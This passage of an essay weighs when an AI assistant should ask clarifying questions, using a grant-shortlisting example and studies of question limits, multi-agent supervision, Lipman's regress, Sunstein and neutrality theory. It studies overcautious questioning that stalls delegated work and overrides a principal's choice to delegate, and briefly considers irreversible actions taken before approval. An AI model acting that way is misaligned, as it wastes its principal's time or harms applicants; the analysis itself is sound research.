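To check the measure against human opinion, the researchers showed two professional annotators 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher calculated cost more tiring 75% of the time. Most of this agreement came from w, which alone matched their judgments 73.6% of the time. The number of words in the questions matched 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. People seem to mind a pointless question more than a long one, though these annotators were reading other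 people's conversations, not answering the questions themselves.

The scoring model rated whether a question was worth asking by whether the answer was missing from the conversation, whether the agent could look it up, whether the task needed it and whether the user could supply it. In the hardship fund case, deciding whether the task needs an answer about regional balance again requires a judgment about what matters, since a shortlist can be complete without any regional balance.

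Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions and earned 49.4 points out of 100. Limiting them to one question cut the attention cost by 73% and lowered their score by 7.1 points, while a limit of three cut the attention cost by 36% and lowered the score by 2.8. Agents limited to one question kept 49% of the points that asking added, and agents limited to three kept 80%. Zhang and colleagues report higher figures, 86% and 94%, because they count the whole reward, much of which agents earned without asking anything. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a fixed limit, reduced the attention cost by just 16%.

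Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on how many points a user would give up to avoid one unit of demand on their attention. The questions that agents asked beyond a limit of three added about 1.8 points per unit, so the limit benefits a user who would give up three points but not one who would give up only one. The researchers note that the number of points a user would give up differs from user to user and that nobody knows it in advance.

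Limiting the number of questions doesn't ensure that an agent asks the right ones. In a shopping test where each user withheld about seven requirements, agents with no question limit learned only 31% of them. An assistant can therefore ask too many questions and still miss most of the user's requirements.

### One person, several assistants

A limit for each task may not be enough if the director has several assistants at work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one person supervising several agents, each missing one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the information, work on other parts of its task, wait, or send the person a question. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The model has separate costs for each period of delay, each search, each notification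 and each answer.

Suppose the director has one assistant working on the shortlist and another on a newsletter. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for the shortlist and 1 for the newsletter. The shortlist assistant has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the files, and the newsletter assistant has a 10% chance. In an example from the paper that uses these numbers, the director should answer the shortlist question first, for a total expected loss of 6.10 rather than 6.14.

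A third assistant, which is writing a report for the trustees, changes the best order. Each period it waits adds only 0.5 to the total, but it has no chance of finding the answer by itself. The director should now answer the newsletter question first, which gives a total of 7.36 rather than 7.65. The shortlist assistant will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free to help with the report. Wang and colleagues use this example to prove that no method that scores each question separately can always give the best order.

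They also show that an assistant can sometimes do better by asking more often. If it has other useful work, it can send its question early and keep working while it waits. In one of their examples, having that other work raises the chance that the person has to answer a question from 50% to 75%, but asking early is still the better policy.

In the model, the person's answers are always correct, however many she has already given, so careless replies are left out. How much a day's delay matters for each task is also an input. If the files can't settle any of the questions and the assistants have no other work, it's best to start with the task whose delay matters most. Somebody still has to decide that a day's wait for three hundred households matters four times as much as a day's wait for a newsletter, rather than forty times.

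### Is the cost only a matter of efficiency?

The lower an assistant's threshold for asking, the more of the director's time it uses and the less it relies on its own guesses. Suppose it meets 40 unclear points in a month and each question takes her 10 minutes to answer. Answering questions about all of them would take her nearly seven hours. If the assistant asks about only the ten most doubtful and guesses the other 30, she spends 100 minutes. If a tenth of those guesses are wrong, asking about every point would take five more hours of her time and prevent three mistakes, or 100 minutes for each.

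How often to ask is partly a question of values, even though a developer could count both minutes and mistakes and run trials to find the threshold that works best.

This is true of many questions. When Deng and colleagues trained a model to ask only informative questions, the agents got answers to fewer questions and completed more tasks. An assistant that stops asking for things it could find in the files saves the director's time without making her shortlist worse. We can call these improvements without weighing her time against the applicants' losses.

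Once the assistant has dropped its pointless questions, however, it can usually prevent more mistakes only by taking more of her time. Trials can show that preventing each mistake takes 100 minutes, but not whether that is too much. It seems too much to prevent a misfiled letter, but well worth it to prevent a family's eviction.

The director's time is easier to measure in money than a wrong guess is. If the fund pays her £40 an hour, 100 minutes costs about £67, much less than a £500 grant. But a wrong guess about "strongest" would send the £500 to a different household, not destroy it. Whether that is a loss depends on what the fund is for, which the assistant was going to ask.

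## Can the principal set the rules for being asked?

The strongest reply to the objection is that the director can make the procedural judgments herself. She can't foresee every unclear instruction, but she can give the assistant a standing instruction, such as "check with me before excluding anyone". The assistant would then follow her view of when to ask. Herd's proposal relies on such rules, since the principal sets the threshold for checking.

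Such rules can change what an assistant does. The agent in the *LHAW* experiment asked a third fewer questions when a note described the user as a busy executive. A rule also takes up the director's time only once, and her trustees can read and object to it without looking at any applications. But a rule about asking is itself an instruction, so it can also be read in several ways.

### From one rule to the next

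A shortlist of twenty leaves out 280 households. If "excluding" covers all of them, the assistant has to check with the director 280 times, which would take her nearly 47 hours at ten minutes each. She may have meant only the households the assistant rules out as ineligible, such as relatives of staff. Or she may have meant that she wants to approve rejections before any letters go out.

The assistant could ask her which she meant, but her rule is about excluding people and doesn't cover questions about the rule, so the assistant would be asking on its own judgment. Suppose she foresees this and adds, "Ask me if you're unsure what one of my rules means." Almost every rule is unclear in some cases. For example, "anyone" may or may not include a household that has withdrawn its application. An assistant that asked at the slightest doubt would keep her busy all morning, so she adds, "but only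 if it matters". To follow that, the assistant has to judge what matters to her, which her rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

The principal can keep adding rules about when the assistant should ask, but the assistant has to interpret each one, as well as her answers to its questions about them. When it reads her first rule, none of her other rules is in force yet, so whether it asks about that rule depends on a default from its developer. She can replace the default later, but only with instructions that the assistant reads while the default still applies.

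People cope with this all the time. A new employee given the same rule would probably guess that it was about letters, or ask once, and then get on with the work. The regress means that the director can't supply every rule herself, but it doesn't follow that the default will be bad.

### How Lipman closes the regress

The economist Barton Lipman (1991) studied a more general version of this problem in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Some economists explain imperfect decisions by assuming that thinking takes time and effort, and that people use whichever decision procedure best balances these against the quality of the result. But finding the best procedure may be as hard as finding the best action. People would then need a procedure for choosing procedures, another for choosing that one, and so on.

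In one of his examples, a person can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, and can either guess or try to work it out. They may not know whether their calculator can test the number. That gives them further options, such as buying a book of algorithms, and they may be unsure about those too.

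Let O be a set of options, U(O) the person's uncertainty about them, and D(U(O)) the options the person has once we include every way of reducing that uncertainty. The regress stops if there is a set for which

O = D(U(O)),

because every way of reducing the uncertainty is then already among the options.

Lipman proves that such a set exists under two main conditions. No single computation can draw on too many aspects of the person's uncertainty, and adding new options must not change how the person sees the old ones. Even then, an infinite sequence of levels may not be enough, because a procedure that uses something from every level doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore extends the sequence past infinity, using transfinite numbers, until there are no new procedures to add. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws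 on finitely many aspects, and the number of steps is limited.

An assistant that can ask only a few multiple-choice questions comes close to meeting these simpler conditions. It also doesn't have to work through all the levels. In Lipman's account, the economist builds the sequence to describe the person's options, and the person takes the one that looks best, which may be to think a bit more. Similarly, the assistant can rank the applications, ask about "strongest" or ask about the director's rule, whichever looks best.

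So the director's rules don't commit anyone to an endless task. But the regress ends with the assistant's own view of its options. Lipman takes that view as given and accepts that it may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". He adds that his proof doesn't show how to construct the set, and that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. If the assistant is sure from the start that "excluding" refers only to ineligible applicants, it will act on that reading without asking, which is consistent with Lipman's result even though the reading may be wrong.

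Lipman also expects people to behave differently depending on how a problem is laid out. Someone choosing among 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may well use the first if the better one is in row 20,000. The director's rule may similarly have more influence if it is on the first line of her instructions than if it is on page 14.

### Rules that need little interpretation

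Even if the assistant must always use some judgment, the director can choose rules that require very little. One such rule is "Send nothing to an applicant until I have approved it," because the assistant can easily tell whether it is about to send a message, and the foundation's software could block the message anyway. "Ask me if it matters," by contrast, leaves almost all the judgment to the assistant.

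This second rule also works when the assistant is confidently wrong, because it depends on what the assistant does rather than on whether it has doubts.

The director could write similar rules about the form of a question. She might require the assistant to offer at least three readings, leave space for one of her own, and put any assumption at the top of the page. She could check all of this at a glance. But a rule that requires three readings doesn't determine which three. If she listed them in advance, she would be doing the assistant's work herself, and she would have to do it again for the next instruction.

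Simple rules can also work badly. If the director requires approval for every message, the assistant will have to ask her even about a note that confirms a phone number. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, describe the same trade-off in decision trees that tell an AI system how to handle political questions. A fixed tree is transparent and gives consistent results, but it is rigid and contains its designers' biases. The director's rules would also contain her biases, though her trustees could find them by reading the rules.

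### When the principal would rather not choose

The director may also want fewer questions than any of these rules would produce. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) notes that people often prefer to leave a decision to someone else. They may lack time and attention, or know that they lack information or are likely to be biased. Many would like an institution they trust to choose their health or retirement plan, and some would pay for this. An institution that makes them choose anyway overrides their wishes, and Sunstein argues that this may well be paternalistic even though the institution believes it is leaving them free.

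Suppose the director has met the family facing eviction and doesn't trust herself to be fair to the courier. She hands over the applications partly so that somebody else will decide what "strongest" means. The third step of the argument for asking was that if the assistant asks, the principal chooses. But the director has already chosen to delegate that decision, and an assistant that won't start until she picks a reading overrides her choice.

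Sunstein's *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (2017) recommends what he calls simplified active choosing, in which people can either choose or accept a default. The assistant might ask, "Should I rank by need or by best use of the money? If you'd rather not decide, I'll rank by need." This lets her delegate without assuming that she wants to. She still has to read the question, though, and someone has to pick the default, which will often determine the shortlist because people tend to keep defaults.

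One answer a defender of asking can give Sunstein is that paternalism usually means overriding people for their own good, and most clarifying questions have nothing to do with that. A butcher who asks which cut you want is trying to fill your order. But once the director has said "you decide", the assistant needs some other justification for asking again.

Possible harm to applicants could justify making a reluctant hardship fund director decide what "strongest" means. When someone delegates the choice of a pension, a mistake mostly harms that person, but a mistake about "strongest" harms households that didn't agree to the delegation. Sunstein thinks whether people should have to choose depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm errors would do. For the hardship fund, that comparison has to include harm to the applicants.

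A defender could also say that she has no right to delegate the decision. If the trustees appointed her to judge what the fund is for, she shouldn't leave that judgment to software or a temp. This may well be right, but an assistant that acted on it would be taking a position on how the foundation should be run. The trustees are better placed to make that rule.

The last answer is that a director who always delegates never works out what she thinks the fund is for. This is probably true, but it is a reason to force a choice on her for her own good, which Sunstein objects to.

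Without a standing instruction, the assistant can't easily tell whether she has left the meaning of "strongest" up to it or has never thought about it. She could settle this by saying, "Use your judgment on the ranking, and tell me what you did." The assistant would then make the value judgment openly and with her permission. That is a respectable arrangement, but it means accepting that the assistant does make a value judgment.

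### Are judgments about how to ask less serious?

Even if the assistant can't avoid every procedural judgment, a defender of asking can argue that these judgments do less harm than choosing an interpretation without asking.

One reason is that the assistant can disclose these judgments. It can record that it considered need, best use of the money and longest wait, and that it asked only about the first two because the third seemed unlikely. The director can correct such a judgment once ("always consider regions") and benefit in every later round. The trustees can also examine one policy on asking far more easily than a hundred separate rankings.

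However, an assistant can disclose only what it knows it did. Its record would list the readings it rejected but not the ones it never thought of, and the director can't correct the omission of an option she has never seen. A bad procedural judgment can also do more harm than a wrong guess about "strongest", which spoils only one shortlist. A habit of never mentioning regions affects every round until somebody notices.

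The other reason is that the assistant can apply the same procedure to rival readings. It can't rank by need and by best use at the same time, but it can describe both in the same way. Whether this makes a question neutral depends on the kind of neutrality we expect. The political theorist Alan Patten compares several kinds in *Liberal Neutrality*. He is writing about states whose citizens disagree about how to live, but three of his standards fit the assistant's question well.

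Under neutrality of aim, a state must not try to make any way of life more or less successful. Patten thinks this kind of standard is too permissive. A government might give the majority religion official status only to strengthen its own authority. Its aim would be neutral, but most people would say its policy wasn't. Similarly, an assistant might name best use first, or describe it more fully, because that criterion is easier to score from the application forms. It wouldn't be trying to promote best use, but the director would still get a slanted question.

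Neutrality of effects requires that a policy not make some ways of life more successful than others, compared with a suitable baseline, unless other policies offset the difference. Almost every policy fails this test. Even basic freedoms make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, because people can leave them. For a question, the baseline would be what the director would have chosen without being asked, but if she is undecided, there may be no such choice. A question may also change her mind and still be a good one. If she sees from five sample households that "need" mostly means large credit-card debts, she may reasonably turn against it.

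Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to accommodate rival ways of life equally, whatever the results. He imagines a local authority that opens a field to any team sport. Nearly everyone wants softball, and the few cricketers can't find enough people for a game. The authority has still treated both groups equally, because both have the same right to book the field.

This standard suits clarifying questions best. The assistant can give each reading a similar description, one drawback and the same number of sample households, and put the readings in random order. The director and her trustees can check all this from the question itself, without knowing what the assistant was trying to achieve or what the director would otherwise have said.

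Equal treatment needs a measure of what each side receives, and Patten accepts that this measure has to be independent of the results. A philanthropist can use money as the measure and give two projects the same amount. Counting words works less well for a question, because "a family about to lose its home" is more vivid than "a grant that achieves a lot", though the phrases are nearly the same length. To make them equally vivid, the assistant would have to consider how strongly each one moves people, which means judging the question by its effects.

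The field also differs from a list of readings because anyone can book it, including players of a sport the authority has never heard of. The closest equivalent is an open question, which treats regional balance the same as need, although regional balance may still do as badly as cricket if the director doesn't think of it. A list is more like another of Patten's examples, in which a local government builds a skateboard park and then tries to provide comparable facilities for people with other tastes, such as skating rinks and squash courts. Somebody has to decide which facilities to build. Equal treatment is therefore a good test of how an assistant presents the readings on its list, but it can't show that the list is complete.

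The assistant also doesn't have to treat every possible reading equally. "Strongest" could mean the applicants with the best connections to donors, but it would be odd to give that reading the same space as one based on need. In Patten's account, neutrality rests on the non-neutral value that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue their own way of life. A state can therefore refuse equal treatment to ways of life that deny others this opportunity. The assistant's neutrality could similarly rest on the director's authority to decide how to carry out the fund's purpose, which wouldn't extend to favours for donors' friends. Leaving that reading out is still a value judgment, but the assistant could defend it openly.

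### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible for AI systems. A moderate position between left and right is still a position, and taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers add biases. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can be sure of a policy's consequences or the intentions behind it.

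The researchers still propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, which they treat as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. They rate each method on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to different viewpoints, and the user's control, and none satisfies all five criteria. The ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and they concern political questions, but two of the methods closely resemble the assistant's options.

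Offering the director several readings is like "reasonable pluralism", in which a system presents every reasonable viewpoint. This approach is credited with usefulness, fairness and user control, but not clarity or safety. The answers become long, and people disagree about what counts as reasonable. Stating an assumption is like "output transparency", in which a system gives a biased answer and labels it as such. This is credited with usefulness, clarity and user control, but not fairness or safety. Both leave the user in control, but a question that offers several readings treats them more fairly, while a stated assumption makes it clearer which one the assistant used.

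A third method, "reflective neutrality", matches each user with a system that shares the user's bias. The director would get roughly this if she wrote all the rules for being asked. The method gets a mark for user control but not for fairness, and that seems right for the hardship fund. An assistant that asked only about things the director considers important would suit her well, but it would never prompt her to think about anything else.

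Fisher and colleagues also warn that a system can be biased overall even if each answer looks harmless, for instance if it refuses political requests from only one side. Clarifying questions carry the same risk. Suppose the assistant starts work at once when a director asks for a list based on need, but replies "Are you sure?" when she asks for one based on best use. Each question is reasonable, but together they make it slightly harder to get a list based on best use. The director probably wouldn't notice this in her own conversations, but a developer could find it by comparing many conversations.

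### Asking or stating an assumption

In the earlier calculation, silently guessing that "strongest" meant need had an expected loss of 2, and asking had a loss of 1. For an assistant that states its assumption and goes ahead, let k be the chance that the director spots a wrong assumption in time to prevent the loss. If she can correct it at almost no cost, the expected loss from stating it is

2(1 − k).

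This is less than 1 whenever k is above one half. Stating the assumption is therefore better if she would catch most mistakes, and asking is better if she wouldn't.

The value of k depends largely on what the assistant does next. Suppose it drafts a shortlist, writes "ranked by greatest need" at the top and leaves the draft for her approval. No applicant has been affected yet, and the assistant can redo the ranking in minutes. If she would catch a wrong assumption 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.4, so the assistant should write the draft.

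Now suppose the assistant drafts the list and sends 280 rejection letters before she reads the note. Then k is zero and the expected loss is 2.0, however clearly the assistant stated its assumption. A second letter can't fully undo the first, because by the time it arrives the courier may have sold his van or borrowed the money at a very high interest rate. The assistant should get her answer before it sends anything.

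One task can call for both methods. The assistant could write, "I've started ranking by need. Tell me if you'd prefer to rank by best use of the money. I won't send any letters until you approve the list." She can choose, or accept the default by not replying, but she has to approve the list before the letters go out because a mistake can't be undone after that. She might still approve the list without reading it, which is a good reason for the assistant to repeat its assumption next to the approval button.

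If the director is undecided, stating the assumption also leaves a more accurate record of who chose to go by need. That record helps a trustee who later asks why the courier got nothing.

Neither method helps if the assistant never thought of regions. The pause before the letters go out still gives the director a last chance to notice, if the draft shows where the households live.

Whether a step can be undone is a better basis for a rule than "ask me if it matters", because it depends less on anyone's values, though it still depends on them somewhat. If the family's eviction hearing is on Friday and the director is away until Monday, waiting for her approval can't be undone either, and it harms the household that a ranking by need would have put first. The assistant then has to weigh a grant that might go to the wrong household against one that would arrive too late. The director could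 also write a rule for this case, such as naming a deputy who can approve urgent grants, but only if she thinks of it before she leaves.
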